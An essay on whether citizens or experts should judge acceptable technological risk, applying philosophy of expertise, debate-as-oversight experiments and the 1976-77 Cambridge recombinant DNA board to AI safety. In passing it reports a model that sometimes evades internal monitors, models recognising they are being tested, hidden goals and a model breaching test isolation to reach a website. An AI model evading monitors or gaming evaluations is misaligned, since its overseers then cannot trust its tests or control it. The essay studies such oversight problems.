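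Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more practical answer to Jeffrey. Scientists make many choices before they have any probability to report, including which method to use, which data to count as sound and which background assumptions to make. Each choice could be wrong in a way that harms people. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer in laboratory animals, for example, researchers must choose a level of statistical significance. For a given test, a stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers.

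In Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. If successes came at a constant average rate, this result would rule out a rate above about three per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, or above about 0.9 with 60% confidence. That assumption is generous to the safeguards, because real attackers learn as they go. The second figure sounds more reassuring because it is less than a third of the first, but the evidence is the same.

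Jeffrey could ask the company to publish both figures, which would help, but doing the same for every earlier choice would be much harder. Someone decided what counts as a universal jailbreak, how skilled the testers should be and when to stop testing. In other evaluations, someone has to decide whether to count a run in which the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. Douglas points out that public decision-makers may never learn of such choices, in which case they cannot weigh the possible errors themselves. She adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes.

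Douglas thinks scientists' values should affect only how much risk of error they run, and in which direction, and should never count as evidence for a hypothesis. Her main case was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. She told MSUToday that scientists writing about dioxin regularly justified their judgements by citing concerns about too much or too little regulation. Two honest toxicologists could therefore read the same slides differently because one worried more about cancer and the other about needless costs to industry.

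If Douglas is right, experts and citizens cannot fully separate their work, but they can still divide it loosely. Experts would still estimate the risk, but they would also say which of their choices affected the estimate most and how different choices would change it. Citizens' representatives could also tell evaluators in advance which errors to guard against. In 2001, HSE's procedure for workplace chemicals worked somewhat like this. One committee considered the scientific evidence, and another weighed risks to health against the cost of reducing them. The scientific committee had to make allowances for poor data and for the nature of the toxic effect, which is the kind of judgement Douglas has in mind. It included representatives of employers and employees as well as scientists, so people with a stake in the result were present for the technical work.

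### Whether the public can choose the wrong threshold

Someone who favours deference might object that a threshold can be mistaken too. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government introduced licences for companies offering certain adventure activities. The historical risk of death was low, and governments normally reserve such licensing for much more dangerous work, such as storing explosives, but public consultation had shown support for the rules. An economist might argue that the same effort could have saved more lives elsewhere. In its 2001 calculations, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, and more for risks that people particularly dread. At the basic rate, removing the imaginary AI risk, which averages 100 deaths a year, would be worth £100 million a year. Many technologies bring in far more than that, so a regulator who relied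 on this calculation alone might well allow the system.

Cost-benefit analysis can show that citizens' preferences are inconsistent or expensive, but not that citizens are wrong to care more about children on an organised trip than about adults who take risks for themselves, or to give extra weight to disasters from which a country could not recover. HSE itself treats the analysis as only one of several factors in a decision.

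The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues in *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* that the case for democracy depends on whether anyone has the relevant expertise. If somebody does, and citizens can trust an authority to act on it, democratic decision-making adds little to the chance of getting the answer right. There may still be moral reasons for it, but Peter thinks they are likely to count for less as the stakes rise. If there is no such expertise, perhaps because the experts disagree about the right decision, the case for democracy is strong.

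Peter's argument implies that high stakes favour experts wherever real experts exist, which is a problem for people who say citizens should decide because AI is so dangerous. The argument helps these people if nobody is an expert on how much danger a society should accept. If AI researchers cannot agree on the size of the risk either, the argument also implies that citizens might have a larger role in estimating it than Lowrance allowed.

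A government that leaves acceptable risk to its citizens needs a way to find out which risks they accept. In 2003 the British government held a national debate called GM Nation? on whether to grow genetically modified crops. Evans and Plows report that people who already had an interest in the subject made up most of the audience at about 670 public meetings. The organisers also recruited 77 people to match the population and put them into ten discussion groups. Their views differed from those of the people who had chosen to attend the meetings. A risk threshold based on the public meetings alone would have reflected what the most engaged people wanted. Citizens' panels and elections are two attempts to solve this problem, although few voters choose a candidate for her views on one technology.

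### Who sets the threshold for AI

AI developers currently set most of the thresholds themselves. The leading companies write their own safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and decide whether their models meet the requirements. OpenAI defined the "Critical" level that Astra reached, and Anthropic judged for itself that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough. Neither standard is expressed as a yearly chance of death, so a citizen cannot easily compare either with HSE's limits.

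A British chemical company must also control the risks it creates, but a public regulator sets the limits of what is tolerable. An AI developer could reply that it has to make some decision before each release, and that publishing its own limit where no public body has set one at least gives people something to criticise. Governments can also overrule a developer, as the United States did when it restricted access to Fable 5 in June. Citizens have some indirect influence over such decisions because elected politicians are answerable for them. But when officials later lifted the restrictions, citizens still could not tell how much risk those officials had been willing to accept.

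Governments that take over this role may hand it back to technical experts. Before Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023, the government was recruiting AI researchers and setting up an expert advisory board. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger agreed that the government needed technical expertise, but asked which experts could judge what makes a harm "significant", or to whom a "low risk" system is low risk. They compared AI with cars. Designers had fitted seat belts and crash test dummies to the average male body, and women died at much higher rates as a result. Similarly, the average risk of 1.4 in a million in the worked example might hide a much higher risk to people who depend on a hospital.

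The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until the work has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised the statement, which Bloomberg reported on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists.

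These conditions differ somewhat from Lowrance's division. He would have scientists estimate the risk and the public judge whether that risk is acceptable. The statement requires scientists to agree that development will be safe, which involves judging how much risk is acceptable. The public then has a veto, which it could use for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the loss of jobs. But it could not approve development while scientists remained divided, even if it was willing to take the risk. The statement also does not specify how much public support would count as strong, or whether it would have to come from one country or the whole world.

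*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the results of a US poll that the institute released with the statement. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but the figure does not show this, because people who do not support the status quo may be undecided. The poll also found that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. On that question, most of the public would make its consent depend partly on expert judgement.

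## The case for deferring only to experts who pass tests

If the public's consent is to depend on what scientists agree about, somebody has to decide which scientists count. Tests by OpenAI and Sequitur Research suggested different answers about whether the same model had become more capable in biology, and a citizen willing to defer could not defer to both. Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. He asks whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one supposed expert more than another while remaining a layperson. The layperson has no time to train in the field and too little confidence in her own opinions about it to judge the experts by them, so she has to rely on evidence about the experts themselves.

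Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. People who would defer only to experts who pass tests use this list or a similar one as the tests. As Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo note in *Non experts* (2023), Goldman gives no details on how to combine the results. So a citizen who finds an expert with excellent credentials and a large financial stake has to decide for herself which matters more.

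### The experts' arguments

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a layperson cannot check. "The model scored lower because it recognised the test" is an example. A layperson can still observe how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more, even though the layperson cannot tell whether the answers are correct.

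A citizen could try this on claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability. She could read the developer's system card alongside an outside group's report and check whether either addresses the other's results. Failing to respond would count slightly against either side, although a small research group may not have time to reply, while a company can pay people to do it.

Goldman warns that quick and polished replies may result from coaching. Levy (2024) is more pessimistic. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, he expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. He thinks disputes about climate change probably persist partly because both sides seem to have good answers.

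### Agreement and independence

A citizen can more easily find out whether other experts agree. From 1923 to 1993, under the governing test, American courts admitted scientific testimony only if its underlying principle had gained general acceptance in the field. To assess a claim that safeguards resist jailbreaks, a citizen could compare the developer's results with those of government institutes and academic groups. In June, she would have found that the UK AI Security Institute's brief test of Fable 5 was less reassuring than the bug bounty.

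Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each is as reliable as he is.

Bayes' theorem shows why. Suppose a citizen has no idea whether a safeguard works, so she starts at even odds. An expert who is 80% reliable approves 80% of working safeguards and 20% of faulty ones. Approval is therefore four times as likely if the safeguard works, and it moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If three such experts approve independently, the ratios multiply:

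4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the probability is 64/65, or about 98%

Suppose the other two experts only repeat what the first one said. They would have approved whether or not the safeguard worked, so each contributes a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 80%. In an intermediate case, the other two read the first expert's analysis and judge it separately, each endorsing it 90% of the time when it is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. Each endorsement then contributes a ratio of 2.

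| How the other two experts reached their view | Combined ratio | Probability that the safeguard works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 98% |
| Checking the first expert's analysis | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 | 94% |
| Repeating the first expert | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 80% |

Goldman points out that a follower may add no evidence even if she does not always agree with the first expert. If she agrees only 40% of the time, but is just as likely to agree when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right, her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1. A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose two independent experts approve a safeguard and ten others reject it, but nine of those ten are repeating the tenth. If each independent opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the odds start even, they become 16 to 4 in favour of the safeguard.

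In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) calls Goldman's idea the non-independence principle and denies that it is true in general. He argues that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey also rejects the principle, and her cases show how an opinion can depend on someone else's and still count as evidence. Barnett explains these cases in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad's agreement is some evidence that Beth is right if he first checked the answer or satisfied himself that she was good at logic, but not if he copied blindly.

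Goldman also accepts that someone who critically examines another expert's reasons adds evidence, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the calculation, Chad's care makes him more likely to agree with Beth when she is right than when she is wrong, so his ratio is above 1. Barnett defends a narrower principle that Lackey's cases do not refute. Under this principle, an opinion adds no evidence if someone who knew the opinions already counted could have predicted it with certainty.

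In his main example, Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge it by how it struts. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the others judge it to be male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely, because only two methods are in conflict. Similarly, if 50 laboratories correctly score the same transcripts with the same automated grader, their agreement adds nothing to one laboratory's result.

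Coady thinks Goldman's principle is still partly right, and uses the economics of information cascades to show why. In a cascade, people see what others have decided and sensibly ignore their own evidence. Suppose evaluators with 80% reliable tests announce their verdicts in turn, and the first two approve a safeguard based on their own tests. If the safeguard fails the third evaluator's test, the odds that it works are still 4 to 1, so she approves it too, and so does everyone after her. A hundred approvals are then no better evidence than the first two, which leave a 6% chance that the safeguard is faulty. An observer who saw only the verdicts could mistake the result for overwhelming agreement.

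Coady still offers a qualified defence of relying on how many experts hold a view. Citizens assessing AI evaluations can at least ask whether the evaluators ran separate tests and published before seeing one another's results. Levy doubts that such questions help them much. Scientists have to rely on each other, as when a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and only someone who knows a field well can tell how much reliance is healthy. People who reject a consensus often concede that most experts disagree with them but attribute this to groupthink, and a layperson can't easily show that they are wrong.

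### Credentials

Goldman considers credentials a form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and basic claims they themselves accept. If those methods are bad, a degree in them is weak evidence of expertise. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

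When a report claims that a model has no hidden goals, a layperson can assess little besides the credentials of the people who wrote it. She could check whether the report names its authors, what they have published on the subject, and whether researchers at other institutions cite them. She would learn who has studied the problem, but not whether anyone's methods can detect a hidden goal.

Credentials also help little when both sides have them. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of campaigners against mainstream science. The same problem arises in AI, without any suggestion of bad faith. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement against building superintelligence, while LeCun has long dismissed fears that AI will destroy humanity.

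### Interests and biases

Information about experts' interests is often among the easiest to find. To show that these interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap, however, could have arisen because companies chose to fund studies of drugs that already looked promising.

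When an expert claims that safeguards are good enough for general release, a citizen can check who employs the expert, who paid for the evaluation, and whether the developer could veto publication. Because a developer has a financial interest in a release, its reassurances are less credible, but its admissions, such as OpenAI's report that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors, are more credible.

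This test is hard to apply when everyone has an interest. Levy notes that climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, as their opponents often point out. AI critics may also raise money or build careers on warnings. Levy does not think these pressures are equal, but he doubts that a layperson who seriously wonders whom to trust can compare them. A bias that affects a whole field is even harder to detect, because the other experts a citizen might consult share it. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders.

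### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can have. Laypeople can sometimes check a claim later even if they couldn't evaluate it when the expert made it. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that most people do not. This is especially clear when there are many ways to be wrong, as there were for the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon. Once laypeople have identified a few experts in this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

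Citizens can sometimes check claims about containment too. If a company assures the public that its test systems are isolated and a model then gets into someone else's website, a citizen can read about it in the news, provided the company or the victim discloses it. She could also note which developers' claims about jailbreaks held up six months after release.

Testing experts by their forecasting records works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 100. Even if the more worried expert is right, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. A citizen who first thought the two equally likely to be right should be only about 52% confident in the more optimistic one after such a decade. Even if AI researchers forecast benchmark results well, that skill may not carry over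 to catastrophes.

Track records can mislead even when everyone can see them. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model in which simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once a round and can see how accurate everyone's past predictions were. In one version, the scientists also adjust their beliefs towards those of the best performers. On average, their beliefs became less accurate than those of scientists who worked alone, and the community got worse at recognising its most accurate members. Some scientists had done well early on by luck, and others copied them. Once most scientists held similar views, their records no longer distinguished good scientists from those who were merely popular.

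Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting one another. Huang also discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which the scientists learn slowly whom to trust and the results are much more optimistic. The lesson for citizens is mainly to wait for a track record before deferring, since a researcher may become famous for one correct prediction about AI long before there are 50 to judge by.

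### What a citizen can find online

Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Levy about laypeople's ability to use these tests. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that people with web access and basic research skills can reliably judge whom to believe about climate change. Her criteria include a hierarchy of expertise. As Levy summarises it, people with a doctorate in the field rank above those with a master's degree, active researchers rank above those who only have a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards rank higher still. Anderson thinks a simple Google search is enough to place someone in the hierarchy.

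Anderson also looks for signs that a person argues irresponsibly, such as evading peer review. Another sign is what she calls dialogic irrationality, as when someone keeps repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo report that she thinks laypeople can discover that climate change deniers do both.

These criteria need some adjustment for AI. A climate scientist who avoided journals would arouse suspicion, but AI developers routinely publish system cards on their own websites without peer review. A citizen who dismissed them all for this would lose most of the evidence about the newest models. The criterion of dialogic irrationality is easier to apply to AI. She could find the main published criticism of a risk report and check whether the developer answers it in the next edition or just repeats the old claim. OpenAI's corrections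 to its Astra system card would count in the company's favour on this criterion.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo compare Goldman's list with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people judge what others tell them. Mercier finds that people ask, among other things, whether a speaker has been right before, whether the majority agrees and whether the speaker has reason to take care. Goldman's tests therefore resemble what people already do. But people systematically depart from this pattern, and sizeable groups still trust anti-science gurus. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo add that nobody has given a systematic empirical account of how laypeople choose the experts they trust.

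### Whether the tests need experts to apply them

Several philosophers think the tests fail because a citizen needs expertise to apply them properly. C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) distinguishes fields by whether outsiders can recognise success. Anyone can tell whether a repaired car starts. But in some fields, which Nguyen calls cognitive islands, only competent people can recognise competence in others. A person with poor judgement in such a field will choose poor advisers, and learning from them can make her judgement worse.

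Lay people can judge experts' success in only some parts of AI safety. They can tell that a jailbreak works when a chatbot gives instructions it was supposed to refuse. But they cannot tell whether a search for hidden goals has succeeded, because a model with well-hidden goals may behave just like a model with none.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts in the same field. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a British advisory committee recommended against vaccinating children aged 12 to 15, citing considerable uncertainty about safety, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it. Watson thinks everybody should have suspended judgement about whether the vaccine was safe for that age group, rather than break the tie by consulting non-experts or by preferring whichever body seemed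 more humble and transparent.

The British government later authorised the vaccine for these children on broader grounds, including disruption to their schooling. Watson treats this as a different kind of disagreement, because the committee and the government were answering different questions. With AI, a citizen has reason to suspend judgement when two evaluators disagree about whether a model can build a working exploit. But if an evaluator and a hospital manager disagree about whether to use the model, both may be right about their own subjects.

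Watson considers indirect signs of expertise, such as credentials and track records, useful for choosing an accountant but increasingly unreliable as the stakes rise. He recommends relying instead on relationships of trust with experts in neighbouring fields. For example, a citizen might ask a hospital security engineer she has known for years about a developer's cyber tests. Citizens who know nobody suitable may have to suspend judgement. This is reasonable advice about what to believe, but most people do not have a friend in computer security, and they may still have to vote or respond to a consultation.

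Levy has a more general objection. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when scientists make confident judgements on disputes outside their own field, and regard those judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that if a virologist should not adjudicate a dispute in economics, a layperson should not adjudicate a dispute in either field. He thinks choosing between experts in a long-running dispute amounts to adjudicating it, because each test depends on technical questions, such as whether a grant distorted somebody's results.

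He accepts that people use the tests and that the tests pick out the right things, but he thinks people use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the big universities will trust a professor at one of them, and someone who thinks the universities are corrupt will apply the same test to different institutions. Both may be equally conscientious, so the test does not explain why one of them ends up with better beliefs.

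Levy therefore proposes to abandon the novice/expert problem and improve the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, societies developed trade associations and laws to guarantee quality. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He acknowledges the danger of giving governments or companies too much power over what people hear. Another difficulty is that whoever designs these arrangements has to know which sources are reliable, and citizens would need a reason to trust the designers.

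Levy's argument is most convincing for old disputes. He remarks that if checking track records were useful, people would usually have done it already. That seems right for climate change, where both sides have had decades to prepare their answers. It is less obviously right for an AI model released last month, because few citizens have looked up its evaluators' funding and methods. A quick search might still expose a weak claim, but it would not settle a disagreement between two capable evaluators about what a test measured.

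### Experiments with debates

Experiments have begun to measure how well people can judge between two better-informed speakers. Many of them build on *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that humans might supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them debate each other. They hoped that a judge who could not find the truth alone could recognise it once the debaters had exposed each other's errors.

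The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer to a question about it. People who had not read the full text chose between the answers no more accurately with the arguments than without them.

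Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had two human debaters argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could show short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

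In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate the answers to questions about a text. Human judges who had not read the text were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Less capable AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is some evidence against Levy's fear that skilled debaters will mislead laypeople, but he was concerned about a skilled debater facing an unskilled expert, and in this study both sides became more persuasive.

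*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed on other tasks, where the debaters' advantage was greater ability. Debate may therefore be better at getting hidden facts to a judge than at making up for the judge's lack of skill.

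The judges in these studies had little reason to care about the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, in which people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged factual claims about Covid-19. Two AI advisers arguing opposite sides improved accuracy by about 10% over a single adviser. People with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics, which fits Levy's suspicion that such methods work best for people whose trust is already well placed.

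Together these studies show that people without specialist knowledge can sometimes do much better than chance at judging between informed opponents, and that hearing both sides is usually better than hearing one. They are weaker evidence that citizens could settle a dispute about AI safety. The researchers knew the right answers, and in the reading tasks one debater always defended the correct one, but when two evaluators disagree about a model, both may be wrong. The judges could also trust that the quotations were genuine, whereas a citizen reading about a safety test often sees only the results the developer chose to publish.

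## The case for lay judgement of safety measures

The judges in the debate experiments only had to pick an answer, and their choice affected nobody else. A government or company that accepts a set of safety measures exposes other people to the remaining risk. Those who want people to judge these measures as citizens argue that knowing more about a risk does not entitle anyone to impose it on others. They also argue that citizens sometimes notice what experts miss. The first claim is about authority and the second is about knowledge, and either could be true without the other.

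### Knowing better and having authority

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but she cannot order him to eat it. Estlund thinks authority needs a justification that no reasonable point of view would reject, and he expects reasonable people to disagree about who the wise are. Even a group chosen for its education might share biases that nobody has yet identified.

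One reply is that safety is a matter of fact. If a classifier lets through one dangerous request in 500, it will do so however the public votes. Estlund can agree, because he is asking who may decide that other people will live with the classifier, and its failure rate does not settle that. Still, on his theory, a democratic decision has authority partly because the procedure tends to get things right, or at least does better than choosing at random. He compares the procedure to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken. If citizens judged safety measures worse than a coin toss would, his theory would give little support to letting them decide.

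Estlund is also writing about commands that people have a duty to obey, whereas a developer that releases a model creates a risk without commanding anyone. Drivers create risks too, and they don't need their neighbours' permission to drive, but they must follow traffic laws that elected legislatures make. Estlund's argument therefore bears most directly on who should write the rules for releasing a model, and less directly on each release.

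Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) objects to what she calls blind deference, in which citizens have to obey policies they can neither influence nor endorse on reflection. Lafont argues that handing decisions to experts may not lead to better policies, because policies usually need people's cooperation and a government cannot get far ahead of what its citizens believe. Nurses who think an AI tool is dangerous may find ways not to use it, however well it did in evaluations.

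Lafont can also accept that a vote does not change the facts. She argues that the people who must live with a decision are owed reasons they could accept, and those reasons can include facts. Her view allows citizens to rely on experts rather than test a classifier themselves, provided they can challenge the experts and make them explain themselves.

### What citizens may know

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the British government stopped farmers in parts of the county from moving or slaughtering their sheep. It expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but some lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which lock it in. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, plants keep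 absorbing caesium and sheep keep eating the plants.

Officials also paid little attention to how hill farming works. In one trial, researchers fenced in sheep on plots treated with a mineral that absorbs caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned, and the researchers later abandoned the trial. Moore (2020) cites the case in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* as an example of a ministry's experts failing to recognise what the farmers knew.

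Wynne's study is strong evidence that officials should have asked the farmers, but weaker evidence for lay judgement in general. The farmers had spent their lives with hill sheep, and Evans and Plows would count them as experts without credentials. An office worker from London without that experience could not have helped. A different scientist might also have caught the mistake about the soil, since it was a mistake in chemistry, and a vote could not have settled how caesium behaves in peat. In AI, the equivalent of a hill farmer might be a hospital technician who knows that hospitals must wait months before they can take some machines offline for a security update, when a developer has assumed that they will install it within days.

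Another argument for lay judgement applies even if no citizen has special experience. According to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a majority of a group is more likely to be right than any one member if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If each citizen is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine will be right about 73% of the time, a majority of 41 will match an expert who is right 90% of the time, and a majority of 101 will be right about 98% of the time.

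However, if each citizen is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. Citizens who share a misconception, like the people who thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, can easily be right less than half the time. Members of a panel also hear the same witnesses, so their errors are not independent. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust a panel's verdict on a technical question without knowing how its members reached it.

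### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 and 1977 a lay body judged the safety of laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Biologists had worried about this technique before the public did. In 1974 many of them endorsed a voluntary pause on some experiments, and in 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, discussed how research could go ahead. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. These ranked laboratories by physical containment from P1 to P4, the most secure, and also provided for biological containment, the use of organisms unlikely to spread to people.

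*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory brought the issue into city politics. Several of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who regularly picked fights with Harvard, called public hearings after a newspaper ran a cover story on the dispute. He reminded the scientists that most people in the room were laypeople and told them to "refrain from using the alphabet" (MIT, *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). When speakers asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists answered in probabilities, which the audience received poorly, according to Cambridge Day (2026).

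In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had raised the alarm about the research. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

Sullivan decided against a board of scientists. Writing for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that the issue had reached the council because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and that knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views would be extremely hard to find. He also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Instead, he approached residents from different parts of the city himself.

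The members included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, was a sociologist whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People. Sullivan's letter gives the number of members as nine, including the city's health commissioner, while later accounts give eight or seven. Cambridge Day reports that none had done research in biology. Even so, a board with a doctor and an engineer knew more about safety than most groups of neighbours would.

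Sullivan asked the board to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and request laboratory plans and reports from Harvard's and MIT's own biohazard committees. Members met twice a week for about four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* (2023). Scheffler notes that they thought of themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe. This put the burden of proof on the universities, whereas in a criminal trial the same standard protects the defendant.

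The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made these conditions law. Every P3 experiment had to use at least EK2 biological containment, which relied on a strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Institutions had to train all laboratory staff, test the organisms they produced for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any of these organisms had survived in workers' bodies. They also had to investigate any unusual illness among workers and report it to the city.

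The ordinance prohibited experiments that needed more containment than P3 with EK2. It also created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every project and visit laboratories. A violation could cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. If the NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment, the change applied in Cambridge only if the city's committee approved it.

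Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman, told the Crimson that the board had taken these safeguards from other groups' reports, and that the EK2 rule came from a University of Michigan study. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that members wanted this rule because they thought some P4 experiments might later move to P3 laboratories. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, thought the rule was strict enough for P4 experiments. But he and the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's work. The members had mostly compared safeguards that specialists had already designed, which is easier than designing them or estimating a risk from scratch.

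On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0. Vellucci voted for them too, but Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci filed an affidavit recording his opposition. By then two extensions had lengthened the moratorium to about seven months. The moratorium delayed MIT, which had P3 laboratories ready, more than Harvard, which was still building its own.

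### How the decision looks now

Allowing the research now looks like the right decision. Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis has resulted from it anywhere, and that 130 biotechnology companies hold permits for biological research in the city. It is harder to show that the additional safeguards prevented any harm. In 1977 the city's health commissioner knew of no other place with such prohibitions, and laboratories elsewhere did not cause a disaster either. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city's rules kept him from doing experiments that the NIH allowed.

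The board may also have overlooked the danger of bioterrorism. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told the Crimson that people's fears had been both exaggerated and too narrow. Almost all of the discussion was about accidental releases, and he thinks it completely ignored bioterrorism. The scientists at Asilomar had left biological weapons off their agenda too, so experts made the same mistake as laypeople.

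The board's later work is the best evidence that it knew something experts did not. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in East Cambridge. The reconvened board found that many nearby buildings depended on wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and notorious for leaking into basements. A national committee of biologists would probably not have asked about the pipes. Nobody could yet say whether the laboratory would be connected to them, but Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it into the sewers.

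Lay oversight also failed at times. By 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to enforce the rules, which a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed. The city restored and revised the rules, but in June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink.

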